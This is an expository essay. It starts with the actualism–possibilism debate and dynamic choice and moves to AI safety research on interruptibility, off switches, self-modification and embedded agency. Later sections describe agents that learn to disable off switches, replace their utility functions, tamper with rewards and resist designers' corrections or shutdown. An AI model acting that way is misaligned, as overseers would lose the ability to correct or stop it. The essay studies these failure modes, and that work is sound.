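The debate grew out of Hector-Neri Castañeda's 1968 argument that utilitarianism contradicts itself. He assumed that if someone ought to do both A and B, she ought to do each. Harold Zellner later illustrated the problem with a teacher called Tom. The best thing Tom can do is drive to campus and teach his classes, and the second best is to lend his car to two people for a date. But if he drove to campus, he would skip his classes, which is the worst outcome. Since Tom ought to drive to campus and teach, Castañeda's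 assumption implies that he ought to drive to campus. Yet driving there would have worse results than lending the car.

Jackson and Pargetter avoid the contradiction by rejecting the assumption. They say that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought not to accept. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare. Declining (2) is better than accepting (−20) if we compare only those two, but accepting and writing (10) is best if we compare whole plans.

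Procrastinate can't both decline and accept, so it seems he must fail to do something he ought to do. Jackson and Pargetter reply that he can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write the review, the claim that he wouldn't write it after accepting would be false. Accepting would then be better than declining, so he would have no obligation to decline.

This reply works only if there is a definite fact about what he would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) considers a Procrastinate who is merely very unlikely to write the review. If the chance is 5 percent, accepting is worth

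0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−20) = −18.5,

so he ought to decline. Now suppose that he accepts and, against the odds, writes the review. The chance was still only 5 percent when he accepted, so he still ought to have declined. He has therefore failed to do something he ought to have done, even though everything turned out for the best.

The essay denies that Procrastinate has an obligation to accept and write. It argues that reasons can guide a person in choosing an act, but not in performing a whole sequence of acts. On this view, Procrastinate ought to decline, although it would be good if he failed to decline and then wrote the review. But people do seem to adopt plans for reasons, and a decision made now sometimes settles what they will do later.

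Comparing different sets of options can give strange results even when no later acts are involved. Suppose someone can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, in that order from best to worst. If he didn't gamble, he would kill someone. When we compare only gambling and not gambling, Jackson and Pargetter have to say that he ought to gamble, although he could go to work. They can add that when we compare all three options, he ought to go to work. But he still needs to know which comparison to act on.

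### Futures that an agent can secure now

In Smith's 1978 paper, a driver called Jones is behind a slow truck in a tunnel. It would be best for her to stay in her lane without accelerating, but she is going to change lanes without accelerating, which is illegal and will disrupt traffic. Since she is going to change lanes, it would be better to accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. Since she isn't going to accelerate, it would be better to stay in her lane. But if she did both, she would accelerate in her lane and hit the truck, which is the worst outcome.

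The mistake is to treat part of what Jones is deciding as already settled while judging the rest. The evaluator that forecast A for the second act regardless of the first made a similar mistake. Smith instead judges everything the agent does at one moment as a single option. She counts a series of later acts as an option only when the agent would carry it out if they now wanted to.

Views of this kind are called *securitism*. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman define the central idea: a person can secure a series of acts if she would perform the series given some intention she can form now. For a securitist, what Procrastinate should do depends on why he wouldn't write the review. If his acceptance would be a false promise, but he would write the review if he sincerely decided today to do so, he ought to accept and write it. If he would not write the review whatever he decided today, he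 ought to decline.

| View | He would write it if he decided to today | He would not write it whatever he decided today |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | accept | accept |
| Simple actualism | decline | decline |
| Securitism | accept | decline |

The table assumes that, under his present intentions, Procrastinate would accept and then not write the review. The securitist's verdicts seem right to many people because they hold him only to what he can decide now.

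Douglas Portmore's version, published in 2011, adds that the agent must be able to secure the acts without having attitudes she ought not to have. Suppose that at 2 p.m. Doug can ensure that he eats a healthy dinner at six only by irrationally convincing himself that his life depends on it. Then at 2 p.m. he has no obligation to eat that dinner.

Securitists still excuse some people because of their vices. If no decision the murderer made today would stop him from killing ten people tomorrow, they too have to say that he ought to kill one person today. The obligation also changes oddly over time, as a case adapted from Jacob Ross shows. Sally is a good person, but kidnappers will corrupt her, and nothing she decides now would ensure that she kills nobody on a certain day in five years. The best she can secure is killing one person that day instead of two. On Portmore's view, she now ought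 to kill exactly one person then. But when the day comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone, so she will then be obligated to kill nobody.

Ross thinks that Sally ought, at every time, to do the best she can at that time, so she never has an obligation to kill. A securitist can reply that, when Sally is planning, a future self she can't control is like another person. That seems a good reason for her to plan around the killing, but a poor reason to say that she *ought* to commit it.

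Some philosophers therefore use more than one kind of "ought". In *Moral Obligations*, Timmerman and Cohen (2016) defend two hybrid accounts, each with two moral "oughts", and say these accounts keep the benefits of both actualism and possibilism. One can then say that Procrastinate ought, in one sense, to accept and write the review and, in another, to decline.

Michael McKinsey had already proposed a ranking of obligations in 1979. Suppose Ben can press no button, which kills nobody, or one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people. If he presses the third, he violates a primary obligation to press none, a secondary obligation to press the first instead and a third-level obligation to press the second instead. McKinsey can therefore explain why some wrong acts are worse than others. But Procrastinate has to give the student a single answer, so anyone who uses several "oughts"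 must also say which one should guide his decision. Cohen and Timmerman report in their encyclopedia entry that philosophers have not reached a consensus.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists and decision theorists have studied a related problem, in which people's preferences change from one choice to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes cases where each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns well but the series as a whole serves them badly.

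Suppose Ann has two choices this evening:

1. At seven she can stay at home or go to a party.
2. If she goes, then at ten she can leave or stay until two in the morning.

At seven, she assigns a value of 5 to staying at home, 8 to going and leaving at ten, and 1 to going and staying until two, because she has to work the next day. But at ten, she will assign a value of 6 to leaving and 9 to staying until two.

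In 1955, Robert Strotz distinguished two ways in which someone like Ann might predict her later choice. If she is *naive*, she expects her later self to act on the preferences she has now. If she is *sophisticated*, she correctly predicts what she will do and plans accordingly. Peter Hammond analyzed both kinds of chooser in the 1970s. In 1990, Edward McClennen defended a third kind, the *resolute* chooser, who makes the best plan by her present preferences and keeps to it.

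| Ann's way of choosing | What she expects at seven | What she does | Value by her preferences at seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | If I go, I'll leave at ten | Goes and stays until two | 1 |
| Sophisticated | If I go, I'll stay until two | Stays at home | 5 |
| Resolute | If I go, I'll leave at ten, because that is my plan | Goes and leaves at ten | 8 |

A sophisticated Ann works backwards. She sees that at ten she would choose to stay, so if she goes to the party, she will stay until two. The evaluator solved problems with a last step in the same way, except that Ann has to use the preferences she will have at each step. She chooses as an actualist would advise. A naive Ann goes to the party because going is part of the best plan, as a possibilist would advise, but she doesn't carry out the rest of the plan.

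If Ann is resolute, her prediction is as optimistic as the naive one, but it is true. Keeping to the plan may not be rational, though, because at ten she would rather stay, and the only thing in favor of leaving is a decision she made three hours earlier. McClennen treats the earlier plan as a reason in its own right, and his defense is largely practical. Suppose that at ten Ann would value having stayed at home at only 4. A resolute Ann then does better than a sophisticated Ann by her preferences at both times, with 8 against 5 at seven and 6 against 4 at ten.

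But being resolute is a fact about Ann that she may not be able to change just by seeing its benefits. If she leaves as planned with probability r, going to the party is worth

8r + 1(1 − r) = 7r + 1,

which is greater than 5 only if r is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Below that, she should stay at home or find some outside help. She might, for example, pay a friend to take her home at ten. If this reduces the value of the evening by 1, it leaves her with 7, which is better than staying at home. A sophisticated Ann would pay. A naive Ann would refuse, because she expects to leave at ten anyway.

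Experiments have produced different results on how common each kind of chooser is. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated. In another experiment, the economist John Hey and his colleagues asked people to make two decisions about allocating a sum of money, with a chance event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated and rather few were naive. These results differ too much to establish how people in general plan around their later choices, and no count of choosers could settle whether resolute choice is rational.

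### What an agent could attain and what it will attain

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar distinction in his account of why events matter to people. He thinks an event matters to someone when it changes her attainable utility, meaning how well she expects to achieve her goals. "Attainable" could mean what she *could* achieve if she made the best possible choices from now on, which is close to Q*, or what she *will* achieve given the choices she will actually make, which is close to Qπ. Turner thinks people respond to what they will achieve.

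A man who has forgotten the combination to his safe could still open it, in the sense that he is able to turn the dial to the right numbers. In that sense, he can still attain everything he could before. But he feels the loss at once, because he no longer expects to open the safe.

Turner compares this feeling to the *temporal-difference error* in reinforcement learning, which measures how much better or worse things look after one step than they did before it:

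δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here R is the reward just received, V(s) is the earlier estimate of future value and V(s′) is the new one. Suppose Procrastinate has accepted the review and thinks he will write it with probability 0.9. By the formula for the tool, his prospects are worth 7, and they fall to −5 if he then realizes that the probability is only 0.5. With no reward yet and no discounting, δ is −12, even though the best he could do is still worth 10.

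Turner offers this as a description of how people feel, not a rule for how they should decide. He also leaves open how people form reasonable beliefs about their own later choices, because he thinks nobody knows how to formalize this.

### When self-prediction is an excuse

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen White asks when a person may use predictions about her own free choices in deciding what to do. He imagines a friend who comes into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees saving it would be better; he is only predicting what he will do. White thinks something is wrong with this attitude, because the friend treats his own decision as something to speculate about.

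But people have to plan around their faults. Suppose it would be nice to call your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you would probably end up saying something cruel. Only your own choices would stop you from being kind to her. White thinks it can still be right to send her an email instead.

Berislav Marušić objects that if you predict how you will speak to your mother instead of deciding, you treat something that is up to you as if it weren't. White replies that you can admit that no decision you make today would settle what you say on the phone, and still accept that you will choose what to say and be responsible for it.

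Marušić also argues that self-prediction makes the importance of a reason depend on how likely a person is to act on it. White replies with the case of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. If he goes in to confess, he will probably leave without confessing. But confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway. If a confession is worth 100, a wasted visit loses 1, and the chance that he confesses is 5 percent, going in is worth about 4. His weakness lowers the expected value of going in, but it doesn't make confessing less important.

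This suggests that people should choose the act with the highest expected value, calculated using the probabilities of their own later choices. White thinks this is wrong, and his main example is Pierre. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides to tell it now, while it will get a laugh.

Suppose that keeping the secret for good is worth 10, betraying the friend is worth −5 and the laugh is worth 1. Telling now is then worth −4. If Pierre stays silent today and has a 5 percent chance of keeping the secret for good, silence is worth

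0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−5) = −4.25.

He should tell the secret if he goes by expected value, but White thinks he is only making an excuse. The laugh was always a reason to tell, and loyalty to his friend outweighed it. Predicting that he will fail gives him no new reason to tell.

White therefore proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint." When someone predicts that she won't carry out the best plan, she may choose the second-best one only if reasons that don't conflict with the best plan are enough to justify it. Sending the email passes this test, because you send it to avoid hurting your mother, which is also a reason to call and be kind. Pierre's laugh fails, because he can get it only by betraying his friend. If the laugh doesn't count, telling now is worth −5, so silence is better. Pierre couldn't justify telling the story to cheer someone up either, because loyalty outweighs that reason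 too. But if he would otherwise reveal the secret later, when it would do much more harm to his friend's reputation, White would allow him to reveal it now.

White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps an almost full pack. She will probably start again, and keeping the pack would then save her about $10. Keeping it is compatible with quitting for good, so the constraint doesn't rule it out, but throwing it away would make her more likely to succeed. Perhaps expected value already explains her mistake, since even a slightly better chance of quitting may be worth far more than $10. White is inclined to think this isn't the whole explanation, and that a person committed to quitting should care first about succeeding and only then about the cost of failure.

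His constraint applies only if reasons can conflict in kind. He notes that it would rule nothing out if total happiness were the only thing that mattered. This limits what an evaluator could do with a single number for each act. A rating of −4 for telling the secret includes the laugh, but it doesn't show how much of the rating comes from a reason that Pierre ought to have set aside.

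## Valuing actions that change how the agent will act later

An action can change the agent as well as its surroundings. Someone who drinks before a long drive will drive worse, and an AI that edits its own program may choose differently later. To value such an action, the agent has to decide whether to count the change in its behavior. If its goals will change too, it also has to decide which goals to judge the results by. The simplest case is a program that learns from experience and sometimes acts at random.

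### Two learning rules and a cliff

Many reinforcement learning programs keep a table of estimated action values and correct it after every step. Suppose a program takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. A rule known as Sarsa (for state, action, reward, state, action) waits until the program has taken its next action, a′, and then updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × { r + γ × Q(s′, a′) }

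Another rule, Q-learning, uses the best next action, whether or not the program takes it:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × { r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, determines how far each new experience moves the estimate.

Suppose the AI with the powerful tool starts with an estimate of 0 for building it, and α is 0.1. It builds the tool, gets no immediate reward, and then uses the tool badly, which it already values at −20. Sarsa lowers the estimate for building to −2. Q-learning raises it to 1, because the AI could have used the tool well, which is worth 10. If the AI misuses the tool half the time, then over many repetitions Sarsa's estimate approaches −5, the on-policy value Qπ, and Q-learning's approaches 10, the optimal value Q*. Sarsa is called an *on-policy* method, and Q-learning is called *off-policy* because it can learn about the best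 policy while the AI follows another.

Sutton and Barto use a grid with a cliff along one side to show how this affects behavior. The program loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. Nine times out of ten it makes the move with the highest current value estimate, and otherwise it picks one of four directions at random.

Q-learning learns to walk along the edge, the shortest route, while Sarsa learns a longer route farther from the cliff. At the edge, a random move goes over the cliff one time in four, so each step there carries a 2.5 percent risk of falling and lowers the score by at least 2.5 extra points on average. Walking one row higher adds only two steps to the trip. Q-learning's values are correct for a program that never moves at random, but this program does, so it scores lower during training than it would with Sarsa. If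 the random moves gradually decrease to zero, both methods end up on the shortest route.

### Ignoring interruptions on purpose

Q-learning's mistake about the agent's future actions is harmful at the cliff, but *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) finds a use for it. The paper describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important and earns a bigger reward. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and bring it in. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors and sort. A robot might also learn to disable the button that people use to stop it.

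Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite being interrupted, it learns to act as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

In their example, γ is 0.5 and the agent can stay where it is, earning 0.9 per step, or move to a second state, where it can earn 1 per step. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. But suppose that in the second state people force the agent, at least half the time, to take an action that earns nothing. The move itself earns 1, the next step earns at most 0.5 on average, and everything after that is worth at most 2, so moving is worth at most

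1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75.

An agent that foresees the interruptions stays put, so it isn't safely interruptible.

Sarsa has this problem because it learns from the actions that people force on the agent. Q-learning doesn't, because its updates always use the best next action. A small change fixes Sarsa by updating the estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the forced action, when people interrupt the agent.

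The proofs assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. If people always interrupted it in some situation, it might never learn what to do there, so the probability of interruption has to approach 1 gradually. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

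"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open the case of scheduled interruptions. If people shut a box-carrying robot down at two every night, they would want it to put down its boxes first. The robot would have to foresee the shutdown and prepare for it without trying to prevent it. Q-learning doesn't allow for this because it values each action as if the robot will be free to choose the best action next.

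### Whisky and off switches

Two small test tasks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) show why no single assumption about the future works in every case. In one, an agent walks toward a gold coin worth 50 points and can drink a flask of whisky on the way for an extra 5. After drinking, it moves at random most of the time and has trouble reaching the coin. In the other, a square on the agent's path acts as an off switch, with a 50 percent chance of stopping the agent for good, and the agent can detour to press a button that disables the switch. The agent's designers want it to leave both the whisky and the button alone.

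Leike and colleagues expected on-policy methods such as Sarsa to avoid the whisky and off-policy methods such as Q-learning to have trouble, because Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will walk straight to the gold even when drunk. But they noticed that one off-policy program would quickly learn to avoid the whisky if its updates included the rewards from three actual steps instead of one.

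Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether a method is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict the result. They compared Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa and with evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favor the ones that get the most reward. To make the task easier to learn, they shrank the whisky grid and biased the drunken moves away from the gold.

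| Learning method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action its policy chooses | no | yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action actually carried out | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

Every method gets one task right and the other wrong. A method that accounts for changes to its later actions avoids the whisky but also has a reason to disable the off switch. To get both right, the designers have to decide which changes the agent should foresee. For example, they could record the move a drunk agent intended and treat its stumbling as part of how the world responds. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky, and it could still ignore the off switch.

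The version of Sarsa that learns from the actions actually carried out may also have no self-consistent set of values to learn. Langlois and Everitt prove this with an environment that carries out action 2 whenever the policy is certain to choose action 3. For example, suppose that action 1 ends the task with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, with γ = 0.9. If the policy has any chance of choosing action 1, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always choose action 3. But if it always chooses action 3, the environment will carry out action 2 at the next step. Action 3 is then worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should choose action 1. Like the AI that defies every forecast, this environment reacts to the policy itself and not just to what the agent does.

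### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Whisky changes only how often the agent moves at random, but an agent that can edit its own program might change anything about how it acts later. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines which agents would use this ability, and how.

They distinguish two kinds of self-modification. In *policy modification*, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy it will follow at the next step. In *utility modification*, the second part is a choice of utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is best by that function. An agent that doesn't want to change chooses its present policy or utility function again.

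Learning doesn't count as self-modification in this sense, because a policy can depend on the agent's whole history. A Q-learning program changes its table as it gains experience, but it follows the same rule throughout.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. Its designers want it to look for good moves, but it discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. After that, it gets the highest score even when it loses, and it only needs to stop anyone from changing the function back.

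### Three ways to value a self-modification

Whether the program types the command depends on how it values its actions. Let h be the history so far and h′ the history after action a and the agent's next observation. Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ the ones that a would put in place for the next step. V is the value of what follows, and E is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues compare three definitions:

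Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E{ u′(h′) + γ × V(h′) if the agent follows π }

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E{ u(h′) + γ × V(h′) if the agent follows π }

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E{ u(h′) + γ × V(h′) if the agent follows π′ }

A *hedonistic* agent judges each later moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An *ignorant* agent judges the whole future by its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that after a modification it will follow the new policy. It is like the sophisticated Ann, who foresaw what she would do at ten and judged it by her preferences at seven.

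Suppose the chess program scores an average of 0.6 per step by its original utility function while it plays well. If it makes itself permanently satisfied, it will stop trying and score only 0.1 per step by that function. The discount factor is 0.9, so a score of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The program can type the command while making a good move, so it still scores 0.6 on the present step.

If it never types the command, its prospects are worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 under all three definitions. If it types the command now, the calculations differ:

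- The hedonistic program expects a score of 1 at every step, which is worth 10.
- The ignorant program expects to go on playing well, so its prospects are still worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.
- The realistic program expects to play badly from the next step on, so its prospects are worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

| Definition | Whose utility judges the future? | Does the agent foresee its new policy? | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command | Choice |
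|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future agent's | not in this definition, but it makes no difference | 6 | 10 | type it |
| Ignorant | the present agent's | no | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | the present agent's | yes | 6 | 1.5 | keep its goal |

The hedonistic program wouldn't delay, because typing the command one step later is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, compared with 10 for typing it now. It would type the command even if it could predict its bad play, since the new function gives bad play a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original function, under which typing the command reduces the value of the program's future play from 6 to 1.5, whatever the program predicts.

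An earlier online discussion used the name "Simpleton's Gambit" for a similar temptation to trade one's present goals for others. One participant criticized an agent that planned around opportunities it would predictably not take later. Another proposed an agent that predicts what it will do under its later utility functions but judges the results by its present one. This agent would refuse the gambit, because it doesn't care how satisfied its later self will be. Its proposer compared it to a group of agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game. The proposed agent is essentially the realistic agent, though the participants had trouble writing a correct formula for it.

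### What the theorems prove

All three theorems assume that each step has a utility between 0 and 1, that the agent discounts later steps, and that its utility functions and beliefs about the world are *modification-independent*. Modification-independence means that the agent neither likes nor dislikes a self-modification for its own sake, and expects the modification to affect the world only through the actions that follow.

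The first theorem is that installing a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because it gives the agent a total utility of 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could give.

The second concerns ignorant agents. If all the available policies are modification-independent too, an ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to any two policies that differ only in the modification they make at some step. It might therefore make any modification, including one that ruins it, because its calculation ignores the damage.

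The third is that a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will make only harmless modifications. However many times it changes its policy, each action it takes will be as good, judged by the original utility function, as the one its first policy would have chosen.

The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent could adopt a policy that would act worse than its present one after some observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so adopting that policy has a lower expected value than keeping the present one, and an optimal agent won't do it. Any policy it adopts will therefore also act optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies.

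Bill Hibbard had already shown in 2012 that an optimal agent of this kind *can* leave itself unmodified. But so can ignorant agents, which are indifferent to self-modification. Everitt and colleagues prove that *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in this sense, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Designers therefore don't need to penalize self-modification, which leaves the agent free to make useful changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

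The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches. A realistic agent may adopt a policy under which it would act terribly in some situation, as long as it knows that situation won't arise. The AI that would misuse a tool was likewise safe only because it never built the tool.

### When keeping the same goal is a problem

A realistic agent protects its utility function even if the designers got it wrong. Suppose the designers of the chess program want it to do something else, and that acting on the new utility function would earn it only 0.1 per step as measured by the old one. The realistic program values their correction at 1.5, the same value it gives the command that would make it permanently satisfied. It can't tell an improvement from damage, because it measures both by the function the designers want to replace. An ignorant agent wouldn't resist the correction, but for the same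 reason it wouldn't avoid damaging itself. Q-learning had the same strength with the off switch and the same weakness with the whisky.

Everitt and colleagues describe two related problems. A realistic agent designed to learn its goals gradually by changing its utility function may modify itself to stop learning, since learning would change what it pursues. An agent may also need to try actions that look inferior to discover how the world works. These experiments usually lower its expected utility, so it may remove them from its own program.

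The third theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board. The program could leave its utility function alone and make the chess software report a win in every game. If the function adds up reported rewards, the program would value this highly. Everitt and colleagues call interfering with evidence or rewards that come from outside *wireheading*, and they treat it separately.

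*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the rational choice for an agent intent on maximizing reward, and that such an agent would also have to stop people from switching it off or repairing its reward signal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Everitt and other colleagues have since worked out designs that remove the incentive to tamper, including one that has the agent judge the future by its current reward function. The realistic agent uses its current utility function in a similar way. These arguments describe ideal maximizers, but Langlois and Everitt found that common learning methods don't always maximize reward when something else can change the agent's actions.

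The theorems also assume that the agent knows what each self-modification will do, but in the whisky task the agent has to find out what the flask does to it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) have since adapted this task for agents built on language models. The second paper describes the flask to the agent only as an "item" worth 5 and leaves it to discover the danger from experience.

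### Small mistakes that grow

The safety theorem for realistic agents requires a perfect optimizer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent falls slightly short. They consider an agent whose choice at the start is worth at most ε (epsilon) less than the best one. If it can modify itself, then by step t its expected future utility, measured from that step, may have fallen short by as much as

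min{ ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) }.

The first term grows exponentially with time. The second is the most that any agent could lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Step | Largest possible expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.0 |
| 67 | 10, which is everything |

This happens because of discounting. Losing all value from step 67 onward is a loss of 10 when measured at step 67, but only 0.9^66 × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, when measured at the first step. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might therefore adopt a policy that gives up all value after step 66. Without self-modification, an agent that stays within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation would still be within 0.01 at step 67.

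Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, with or without self-modification. If its beliefs about what it will observe next are wrong by up to 0.01, the bound is about 1.65. These losses can be larger at first than those of the imperfect optimizer, but they don't increase over time, because the agent never adopts a policy that looks worse by its own slightly mistaken standards. The loss from discounting too heavily doesn't grow either. When ε is 0, the first bound is also 0, which recovers the theorem about realistic agents.

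How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If people really care less about later benefits, the total loss is still only 0.01 by their own standard. But if the designers chose a γ of 0.9 only to make planning easier, and care about step 67 as much as step 1, the agent could become useless to them without ever making a mistake that is serious by its discounted measure.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it afterward. They also suggest studying agents that can reason explicitly about their own errors and might therefore be more reluctant to modify themselves.

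The more recent *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines how self-modification affects an agent's ability to learn. Learning theorists can sometimes guarantee that a program trained on enough examples will do nearly as well on new ones as the best model available to it, wherever the examples come from. The paper proves that a self-modifying agent keeps this kind of guarantee if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models it could ever give itself. Capacity is, roughly, how many different patterns a set of models can fit. An agent that keeps enlarging its models to improve its score on the data it has may eventually fit that data perfectly but learn nothing reliable about new cases.

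*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to human correction. People can correct an agent only a limited number of times, and an agent that has changed how it learns may no longer draw the right general lesson from those corrections, even if its performance has improved. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well, since the guarantee has to hold for every possible source of examples, including very unfavorable ones. But an agent that judges a modification only by its present score won't notice the loss. A realistic agent with accurate beliefs would consider the harm of learning badly later, though only as measured by its present utility function.

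## When an agent can foresee the choice it is making

A realistic agent foresees what it will do after it modifies itself, but it still treats its present choice as open. If it knows its own program well enough, it may be able to predict that choice too. This causes a problem because choosing means comparing what would happen under several actions, and an agent that knows which action it will take also knows that it won't take the others.

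The evaluator in the oracle experiment is in a similar position. It knows which act the AI will take, but it has to rate every act on the list.

### Agents inside and outside their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two imaginary agents. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching the results on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head as a function from button presses to pixels, so he only has to find the input with the best output. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

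Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve, so her action is a fact about that world. She will take only one action, and she has no function that takes the alternatives as inputs.

A Markov decision process describes an agent like Alexei. It gives the probabilities P(s′|s, a) for every action, so Qπ(s, a) has a definite value even if π would never select a. The same is true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so none of those environments could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". Emmy is an *embedded agent*. She has no clean channels for input and output, is smaller than her environment, is made of the same kind of parts as it, and can reason about and change herself.

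### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent with a program A and its world with a program U, each of which can refer to the other's code. U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. A works as follows:

1. Spend some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y".
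2. If one of these proofs has x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

A takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. If it searches long enough for a proof, it takes the five, even though the five isn't better.

This is because, in logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. When X is false, the statement is *vacuously* true, no matter what Y is. So if A doesn't return 10, then "if A returns 10, U returns 0" and "if A returns 10, U returns a million" are both true.

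Let C be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0". Now consider this argument:

1. Suppose that C has a proof.
2. A finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of C is true.
4. A doesn't return 10, so the second half of C is vacuously true.
5. Therefore, if C has a proof, C is true.

This seems harmless, because it doesn't show that C has a proof. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 fills the gap. It holds for formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If □X means "X is provable", then

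□(□C → C) → □C.

In words, if the system can prove that C is true whenever C is provable, then it can prove C. The argument above is only about what two short programs do, so the system can carry it out. C therefore has a proof, and A finds it and takes the five.

Every step in this reasoning is correct, and both halves of C are true because A does take the five. The mistake is using C to compare the two actions, since C gives the ten a value of zero only because A doesn't take it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious* proof. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, because it has no false belief to discover. These ratings are self-consistent but bad, like the forecast that led the evaluator to recommend A twice.

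*Issue with the 5 10 problem* objects to the second step because a proof of C may exist without A's search finding it. This is a fair demand for precision, and it is why the agent needs enough time. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length covers agents that eventually stop searching.

Demski and Garrabrant also admit that they rigged the example a little by having A return 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it doesn't. A fairer agent would accept the first proof it found of what each action leads to, and then take the better action. If it looked at short proofs first, it would take the ten here, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they barely get longer when the world becomes harder to predict, because they don't depend on how the world works. In a complicated world, the agent may find a spurious proof first.

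Someone could also supply a spurious proof on purpose. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and checks it. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which Slepnev modeled with agents that search for proofs.) If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem itself. A malicious helper can make this agent act badly by giving it a valid proof.

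### Why comparing is the problem

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains which agents are vulnerable. Consider an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve some fixed goal, such as getting at least seven dollars. If its proof system is sound, this agent can't take the five. It would first have to prove "if I take the five, I get at least seven", but acting on that proof would get it only five dollars and make the statement false, and a sound system proves no false statements. The agent relies only on a conditional about the action it actually takes, so that conditional is never vacuously true.

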